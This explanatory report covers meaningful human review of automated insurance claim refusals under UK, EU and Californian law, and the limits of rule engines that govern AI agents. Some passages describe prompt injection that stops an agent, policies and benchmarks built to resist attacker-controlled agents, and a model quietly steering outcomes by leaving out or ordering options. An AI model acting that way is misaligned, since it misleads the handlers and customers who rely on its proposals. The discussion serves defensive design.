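The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. In the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK insurer can therefore lawfully automate many refusals, but it must tell customers about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide a person who can intervene. The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive categories, where the insurer needs explicit consent or a substantial public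 interest set out in law.

If the insurer prefers to keep a person in each decision, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what that person should do. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data and have the discretion to alter the result. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, along with a record of how the reviewer was involved.

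Three points in the draft matter for no-code engines:

- Designing or building a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. A compliance officer who sets the threshold at 0.90 has therefore taken no part in the claims that pass it.
- Spot checks don't count either, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The insurer's 5% sample is still useful for finding errors, but it doesn't change the legal status of the other 95%.
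- Software that only applies a rule set by a person may not be making a decision at all. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others.

The third point could cover the insurer's rule that blocks a record with a missing claim number, but it wouldn't cover the model's recommendation, which involves evaluating the customer's information.

The ICO has already applied this test to recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence suggested that the tools were in practice making decisions alone. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every application but reads the green ones first and only glances at the red ones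 before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked on each application and could have read the answers.

Successful candidates in the same process may have had a proper review, so the insurer can't prove its refusals are sound by pointing to careful work on large payments. In an ICO example of good practice, a recruiter goes through every score and answer, can consult other material such as CVs, and then makes a final decision on each candidate.

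This guidance isn't final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that a code which courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, as ICO (2026) had announced, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that companies apply the test of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

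### California's definition

California's regulation itself sets a test for the human reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted the rules in July 2025, and companies already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the company uses the technology's output without human involvement.

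According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a law firm's summary, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, and must analyse it along with any other relevant information. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* covers a third condition, that the reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision. An approver who sees only "Refuse, 0.99" and two buttons would fail the second condition, because they have nothing else to analyse.

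An earlier CPPA draft also covered systems that produce a score which a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. Under the final version, a company can rely heavily on a score without falling under these rules, as long as its reviewer meets the three conditions. EU law after the SCHUFA ruling may treat the same score as a decision.

The CPPA also dropped a planned duty to consider whether a system needs human involvement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. That duty would have been part of the risk assessment that companies must complete before they start high-risk processing. The assessment is still required, and FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) notes that companies must hand over the full report if the agency or the state's attorney general demands it.

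The insurer's refusals may fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The definition of a significant decision, as PYMNTS quotes it, covers financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services, but doesn't mention insurance. An insurer that refuses to pay for an operation would still need legal advice on whether it has denied a healthcare service.

California also passed a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. It protects employees, not customers, but it could matter to an insurer that tests its approvers with planted errors. If software flags a Californian approver for missing too many, the insurer shouldn't leave the decision to fire that person to the software.

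### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the system's supplier and the company that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

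A supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the approval screen, but the insurer has to provide the rest, including enough time for reviewers to disagree with the model. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, so a company can't tell from the Act whether oversight that catches 60% of errors is effective.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some trade articles still give the old date of August 2026.

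Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A model that assesses claims for water-damaged floors is probably not high-risk, but the same insurer's health insurance pricing model would be. Given EIOPA's opinion, the insurer's supervisor may still ask about oversight of the claims model.

### What the officer can configure

The laws overlap enough for the insurer to plan one approval step for all of them:

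| Requirement | What a form can set | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement before the decision takes effect (UK) | hold on every refusal letter | starting the review before anyone has told the customer |
| Authority to change the decision (EU, UK, California) | approver's rank, a button to overturn | managers who accept overturned refusals |
| Understanding of the output and its limits (UK, California, AI Act) | access only for trained staff, notes on known weaknesses | training that works |
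| Attention to the relevant information (UK, California) | full claim file on the approval screen | time to read it, and reading it |
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | warning on the screen, planted errors | willingness to disagree with the model |
| A way to contest automated decisions (EU, UK) | objections go to a second person | a fresh look at the claim |

An insurer can set up the items in the middle column in an afternoon with a good no-code product. Those in the right-hand column are harder to achieve, and a setting can undermine them. If the form holds every refusal for approval but the insurer has only enough approvers to spend 30 seconds on each one, the configuration would be correct but nobody would have time to weigh the evidence.

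### Refusals and automatic payments at the insurer

None of these legal sources sets a minimum review time, a share of decisions that a reviewer must overturn, or a confidence score above which a company can leave a decision to software. This holds for Article 22, the SCHUFA judgment, the UK articles, the ICO's draft, California's definition of human involvement, and Articles 14 and 26. The UK could still add a number later, because Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

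A refusal at 0.99 confidence therefore needs as much human involvement as one at 0.72. The insurer is right to require approval for every refusal, and this satisfies Article 22 if approvers read the claim, can overturn the model's decision and act before the refusal letter goes out. If any of these conditions isn't met, the insurer is making automated refusals and must qualify for an exception in the EU or provide the required safeguards in the UK.

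The rule can also miss refusals that the software doesn't label as such. When the model recommends paying €700 of a €1,200 claim, the record is labelled "pay", although the customer has been refused €500. If the engine's "deny" outcome blocks a payment and nobody reviews it, the customer gets no money and no human decision. A time-out that treats no response as approval also leaves the refusal solely automated. The officer can fix all of these in the form by holding partial payments for approval, sending blocked records to a person and never letting a refusal through on a time-out.

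Automatic payment above 0.90 is easier to defend because someone who receives the full €1,200 has little to contest, and these laws don't require a person to check every such payment in advance. But Article 22 doesn't exempt favourable decisions, and the ICO includes both the "provision" and the "denial" of insurance among the effects to consider. The insurer should therefore identify an exception for its EU customers, most likely that the decision is necessary for the contract, and give them a way to reach a person. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act makes this simpler by permitting automated decisions under an insurance contract when the insurer grants the customer's request.

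Even if an exception allows an insurer to automate a decision, Article 22(4) of the GDPR requires explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest when the decision uses health data, such as the data in a dental invoice. An insurer with neither would have to involve a person in paying the invoice, however confident the model is. The officer can add a rule that holds any claim containing health data unless the record shows valid consent, but a lawyer has to decide what counts as valid consent.

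### What an approval log can prove

Suppose a customer complains about a refused claim and the regulator asks the insurer how it decided. The log shows the claim number, the recommendation, the approver's name, the time and the word "approved".

The insurer can make a reasonable case from this entry. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the ICO tells them to record how the human was involved. If the letter system accepts refusals only through the enforcement point, the entry is good evidence that a named person had the case before the letter went out. It also shows that the insurer didn't invent the approver after the complaint. Without a log, the insurer would have to rely on its staff remembering one claim among thousands.

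A critic can use the same log against the insurer. If the approver cleared 240 refusals in two hours, each got 30 seconds on average. The regulator could compare that with the length of the files, or check whether the approver opened them. The employers in the ICO's recruitment report also had a human click for each rejection, and it didn't help them. A log with no sign of thought could be worse for the insurer than no log, because it records the rubber-stamping case by case.

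The approval rate alone isn't enough to show that a review was nominal. If 1% of the model's refusals are wrong, there is about a 60% chance that 50 refusals include no errors, so an approver who has overturned none of them may not have seen a wrong one. Among 1,000 refused claims, there would be about ten errors. If a later check of those claims finds ten wrong refusals and the approver overturned none, the log is strong evidence that the review was nominal.

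So a plain log mainly proves when the approval happened and who gave it. To show that the approver considered the claim, the insurer needs further records. The ICO's draft doesn't list them, but its criteria suggest which ones would help:

- the information on the approver's screen, the documents the approver opened and the time spent on the case
- the approver's own view of the claim, saved before the model's recommendation appeared
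- the contract clause and the facts behind the final decision, in words that fit only this claim
- anything the approver added, such as a phone call to the repair firm
- overturned refusals, and whether a manager later reversed them
- results from planted errors and from random rechecks of approved refusals
- the approver's training, authority and caseload on that day

Some of these records are easy to fake or misread. An approver can open a file without reading it, and a language model can write a plausible reason for every refusal. Overturned refusals and planted errors are more convincing because they show approvers disagreeing with the model when it was wrong. But they describe approvers' work in general, and a court ruling on the refusal of one customer will also want to know what happened in that case. The insurer therefore needs both kinds of record and has to keep them for as long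 as a customer can complain or sue. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

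## What a rule engine can and cannot enforce

The engine can apply its rules only to refusals that pass through it, and its approval log covers only those refusals. Whether "no refusal without human approval" holds therefore depends on how the insurer has connected its systems. Enforcement also depends on the kind of rule, because some rules that are easy to write in a sentence cannot be enforced by allowing or blocking actions.

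### Every decision has to reach the engine

A rule is enforced only if every decision it covers passes through the enforcement point and the engine can stop the decision there. Kaptein and colleagues base their idea of enforced compliance on this, but they describe full coverage as an architectural assumption rather than a proven result. The engine can't enforce any of its rules on an action that bypasses the enforcement point.

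Sometimes the engine receives the decision but can't stop it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of agents run by an outside supplier that may let customers read the logs but not intercept actions. An insurer that bought such an agent could discover a wrongful refusal the next morning but not prevent it.

Products also have coverage limits that an officer won't see in the form. AWS says its rules about earlier events control an agent's actions only if the gateway and everything behind it are in the same AWS account and region. If the insurer's French subsidiary has its own account, the insurer can't assume that a rule created at head office applies there.

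The insurer can check whether the engine covers every decision by comparing the engine's log with the payments and letters that were sent. Suppose the bank lists 8,412 claim payments for a month, but the log contains a matching "allow" for only 8,397 of them. The other 15 went out without the engine's permission. Staff should match payments one by one, because comparing totals could miss an unpermitted payment if a permitted one later failed. They can check refusal letters the same way. This method finds gaps only afterwards, but it works even if nobody knows where they are.

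### An engine can forbid but not make things happen

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one can enforce only *safety properties*, rules of the form "nothing bad happens". A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the breach. Such a monitor can't enforce *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens.

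"No refusal letter goes out without an approval" is a safety property. When the insurer's software tries to send a refusal letter, the engine checks for an approval and blocks the letter if there isn't one.

"Every customer eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property, so no delay, however long, breaks it. A claim that has waited 60 days could still be decided tomorrow, which means there is never a step for the engine to block. A 30-day deadline would make a breach visible on day 31, but the engine still couldn't prevent it, because blocking letters and payments doesn't produce a decision. The insurer needs a mechanism that starts an action, such as a timer that passes the claim to a manager on day 25.

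An insurer that never decided a claim would still comply with the approval rule. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in its own policy engine for AI agents, developed mainly at Google. If someone hides an instruction in a document that persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden tool call, so Sapien has nothing to block. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to extend Dogwood, its language for rules about sequences of actions, to cover rules about what must eventually happen. Such rules could raise an alarm about a neglected claim, but a person or system would still have to decide it.

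The insurer can turn some duties into bans. For example, "Tell the customer why we refused" becomes "no refusal letter without a reason". AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar case, a rule to remove any US Social Security number from a customer's complaint before storing it. The engine can't edit text, but it can reject a complaint that contains such a number, and the agent can then submit a version without it. The ban only guarantees that no complaint with the number is stored, so if the agent gives up after the rejection, the complaint is lost.

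Schneider's result also excludes rules that no single run can break. Suppose the insurer requires its model to make the same recommendation whatever the customer's name. To detect whether a refusal broke this rule, the engine would have to compare it with what the model would have recommended for the same claim under another name. The insurer can test this before release by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in the name, but the engine can't check the rule as each claim comes in.

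### Fields are exact, meanings are not

A rule engine can always determine whether an amount is above €5,000, but it checks only the number in the record. AWS reminds customers that the policy and the tool must use the same units. If the insurer's payment tool counts in cents, a rule for amounts "above 5000" holds every payment of more than €50.

A rule engine can't enforce "no unfair refusals" because the phrase gives it no field to test. AWS gives a similar example, where an instruction to act in the customer's "best financial interest" can't become a rule because it doesn't mention any action, field or person. AWS recommends putting such a requirement into the agent's instructions, tests and training. Its authoring service is meant to set these sentences aside and label them, because forcing them into rules could produce something that passes every technical check but enforces the wrong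 thing.

A classifier, such as the AWS Guardrails filters that AgentCore rules can use, can fill part of this gap by turning a question of meaning into a number. For the ban on Social Security numbers, the engine sends the complaint's text to a filter and blocks the complaint if the filter's confidence is 0.2 or more. The written policy didn't mention a threshold, so the authoring service used the default. A compliance officer could therefore enforce a threshold without having chosen it, and it might be far too strict or too loose for the insurer's documents.

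The engine compares the score with 0.2 exactly, but if the score is wrong, the result can be wrong too. AWS's announcement mentions filters for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an agent reads), harmful content and sensitive information. None of these detects unfair refusals, so the insurer would have to build its own classifier.

Suppose the model refuses 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and the new classifier flags 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the sound ones:

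| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Sound refusals (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. A deny rule based on this classifier would block 495 sound refusals and still let 20 wrong ones through. But the insurer's approvers already see every refusal, so they could use the flags to decide where to spend more time. Spending ten extra minutes on each flagged claim would take about 96 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

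Sapien can prompt a language model for a yes-or-no answer about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, which Tiffany and colleagues describe as a best-effort check. A narrower question may help. The insurer might ask "Does this exclusion clause cover burst pipes?" instead of "Is this refusal fair?". People can agree more easily on the right answer to the first question, so the insurer can measure how often the model gets it wrong.

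Classifiers also complicate the audit, because a language model may give a different answer when an auditor reruns an old claim. Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating the model's answer as one more step in the agent's history. The engine would store the answer and apply a fixed rule to it. An auditor could then confirm that the engine applied the rule correctly, but not that the model's answer was right.

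### A monthly limit needs a memory

Suppose the insurer wants to pay any one repair firm at most €20,000 a month without human approval. A firm sends 12 invoices of €1,800 each in a month, totaling €21,600. Every invoice is below the €5,000 limit, so the engine allows them all.

A lower limit per claim doesn't solve this. With a limit of €500, the firm can still exceed €20,000 by sending 41 invoices. If the firm could send up to 400 invoices a month, the insurer would have to set the limit at €50 to keep the total within €20,000, and people would have to approve nearly every repair. The engine can't work out the monthly total from a single claim, so it needs a record of earlier payments.

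*Stateful* engines keep such a record. Dogwood stores each tool call and its result as an event. According to InfoQ, when the agent requests a payment, the software searches the stored events, calculates the total and puts it into a field. Cedar then compares this field with the limit, as it would any other number. Checks can take longer as the list of events grows.

Whoever writes the rule also has to choose which events to add up. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which the limit is $5,000 and an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it. The two rules differ by a single word, which an officer could easily overlook.

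If a limit counts requests, AWS's documentation leaves it unclear whether blocked ones are included. The authoring guide lists a request event only for authorised requests, but the blog post on writing Dogwood policies says that denied attempts count too. The insurer should test this, because if denied attempts count, one mistaken request for €40,000 could use up the limit and block every small payment after it.

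Even with the right events, AgentCore can't enforce the insurer's monthly limit. Its rules look back at most 24 hours and only within a single session, so the total resets with each new session. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session ID, so AWS warns that these limits don't work as a security control against a determined caller. AWS also says that no rewording of a rule can make it enforce a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions.

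The insurer could enforce the limit by keeping the monthly total in its payment database and having the payment system check it before each transfer. But developers would have to build the check, and the compliance officer might not be able to change the limit without them. The shared record that Kaptein and colleagues propose could also hold such totals, but it is only a design.

AgentCore's memory is more useful within one session. An example rule in AWS's guide permits transfers only to an account the agent looked up earlier in the session. With a similar rule, the insurer could restrict payments to the account number in the customer's contract. If the agent made up an account number, the engine would block even a €20 payment, which a limit on amounts could not do.

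### Fixing the order of steps

Sapien enforces whole sequences of tool calls. A simple policy for the insurer's agent might look like this:

```
read_claim . read_contract@k . pay_claim(account=PREDICATE(same_account))
```

The dots mean "followed by", and "@k" saves the contract under the name k. "same_account" is a short function that compares the requested account with the one in the saved contract. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a map of positions and the calls that lead from one position to the next:

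1. At the start, the only permitted call is read_claim. If the agent tries to pay, Sapien denies the call.
2. Once the agent has read the claim, it may read the contract, and Sapien saves the result as k.
3. The agent may then request a payment. Sapien permits it only if the account matches the one in k.
4. After the payment, no further call fits the policy, so the agent can't pay the same claim twice in this task.

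A policy can also offer alternatives, such as paying the claim or asking for another invoice. Sapien then tracks every position in the policy that fits the calls so far and denies a call only if it fits none of them. It gives the agent the reason for each denial so that the agent can try a permitted step instead. Sapien itself doesn't request human approval, but Tiffany and colleagues say that a company can add an approval step after it.

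In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the policy before the agent reads any outside documents, so a malicious invoice can't influence the rules. This suits a general assistant, because whether it should send money depends on the task. The insurer's agent does much the same job every day, so compliance staff could agree on one sequence and keep it. They are also accountable for the rules, and couldn't easily answer for thousands of policies that nobody had read.

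Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against the worst case, an attacker with complete control of the agent, by checking whether a policy would permit any harmful sequence of actions. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. In Toolathlon, where tasks take more steps, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did, but still permitted the other 15–38%.

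### How many written policies a check on single actions can handle

The insurer would like to know how many of its own policies need a memory or a judgement of meaning. The closest evidence comes from software development. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for their programming agents. They found 1,361 policies in these files and sorted them by what software would need in order to check them:

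| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 29% | never publish directly to the main version |
| The contents of a file | 38% | prefer one programming keyword to another |
| Several actions, in order or linked by data | 16% | run all tests before saving a change |
| A judgement of meaning | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |

Zheng and colleagues describe policies that depend on the order of steps or the flow of data as "invisible to tool-call guardrails". This is true of an engine that checks each tool call separately, but Dogwood or Sapien could enforce some of these policies if every relevant step is a tool call. Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, enforces rules in the operating system, where it can also follow what a program does after a tool starts it. It handles policies about one or more actions, but not policies about meaning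 or the contents of files, so it could cover at most 45% of the policies.

Most of the policies were also too vague to turn into rules as written. Of the 1,127 policies that didn't need a judgement of meaning, only 26.4% named everything a check would need. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "all tests", and 9.4% on the current task. Software could therefore turn only about 22% of all 1,361 policies into fixed rules from the text alone. Of the policies that involved several actions, 95% needed knowledge from outside the text.

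The exact shares will differ in insurance, because programming agents get many instructions about style, while a claims policy probably has more limits and approvals. A language model sorted the statements, although people checked a sample of 100 and found the labels correct. The insurer can sort its own policies the same way before buying an engine. If a third of them need a judgement of meaning, no product will enforce that third exactly, and if many need monthly totals, AgentCore alone won't be enough.

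### Options that never reach the engine

An engine checks the decision it receives, not the alternatives the model dropped. Suppose the customer with the damaged floor is entitled to the full €1,200, but the model offers the claims handler only two choices, to pay €700 or refuse. The handler picks €700, which looks generous next to a refusal. The decision passes every rule, including one that requires a person to approve partial payments, because the handler approved it.

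*Towards Selection as Power*, by two researchers at Santander's AI lab, calls this outcome "cosmetic alignment". Each option complies with the rules and the log is complete, yet the results drift from what the company intended. The model can cause this by leaving options out, changing their order or giving better arguments for one than for another. It can do so without intending to mislead, for example because it was trained on past settlements and learned that the insurer often pays about 60% of such claims.

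One proposal is to have separate software generate the options instead of the model. A controlled process narrows them down, and partly random selection keeps the model from fixing the result in advance. In simulated financial cases, this stopped the model from determining the outcome outright, although some options still came up more often than others.

Random selection would be hard to defend to a customer whose claim has a correct answer. The insurer could use the simpler part of the idea and have ordinary software calculate the full amount due under the contract, then show it to the handler beside the model's proposal. The engine could enforce this by blocking any partial payment whose record lacks the calculated amount. The calculation would work for a fixed price list, but not for disputes about whether the contract covers the damage.

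### The cost of blocking too much

An insurer can prevent every wrong payment by blocking all payments, but then it would pay no valid claims either. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define the aim of an engine as completing as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget.

Adding rules can push an engine in this direction even if each rule is mild. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, each rule returns the probability π that an action would break it, and the engine combines the results:

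v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

The result, v, is meant to be the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. If 20 rules each return 0.02, v is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. An engine set to stop actions above 0.30 would block this one, although each rule alone indicated little risk. The formula is correct only if the rules are independent. If all 20 respond to the same unusual feature, such as a foreign address, the true probability could be as low as 0.02. A compliance officer who adds a rule after every incident could eventually block all foreign claims this way.

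In reported tests, rules interfered with legitimate work to widely varying degrees. Across four models, agents under Sapien's rules completed only a few percent fewer tasks than agents without rules. Palumbo and colleagues compared their engine, Forge, with information-flow control, which restricts where data may go based on where it came from. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as often under both, but agents completed substantially more of their work under Forge. By contrast, the Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues generated for medical records blocked more than half of the ordinary runs that had broken none of the hand-coded rules.

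These results measure different things, because the agents under Sapien and Forge could try again after a block, while Mondl and colleagues only replayed finished runs. A high completion rate can therefore hide many blocks that the agent got around legitimately. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a block can push an agent onto a path that nobody anticipated, so the insurer should check both whether and how the agent completed the task.

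A percentage can also mislead by hiding how often a rule blocks the wrong payments. Suppose the insurer considers blocking automatic payments to any bank account that the customer changed in the past month, because fraudsters often redirect payments. Of its 7,000 automatic payments a month, 210 go to such accounts, and six of those are fraudulent. The rule would block 204 honest payments, which is only 2.9% of all honest payments but 97% of the payments that the rule blocks.

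Whether the rule is worth having depends on what the blocks cost and on the alternative. Suppose each fraud costs €1,200, and each blocked honest customer costs €25 in phone calls and manual work. The insurer could instead hold these payments for a reviewer at €8 each:

| Outcome for the 210 payments | Fraud prevented | Cost | Net benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny | €7,200 | €5,100 | €2,100 |
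| ask, reviewers catch 60% | €4,320 | €1,680 | €2,640 |
| ask, reviewers catch 30% | €2,160 | €1,680 | €480 |

With these figures, "ask" is better than "deny" only if reviewers catch more than about 53% of the frauds. If only three of the 210 payments were fraudulent, "deny" would lose about €1,600 a month, while "ask" would still save the insurer €480 if reviewers caught 60%. None of these figures includes the harm to an honest customer who waits an extra week for money to repair a flooded kitchen, so the compliance officer has to decide how much weight to give that delay.
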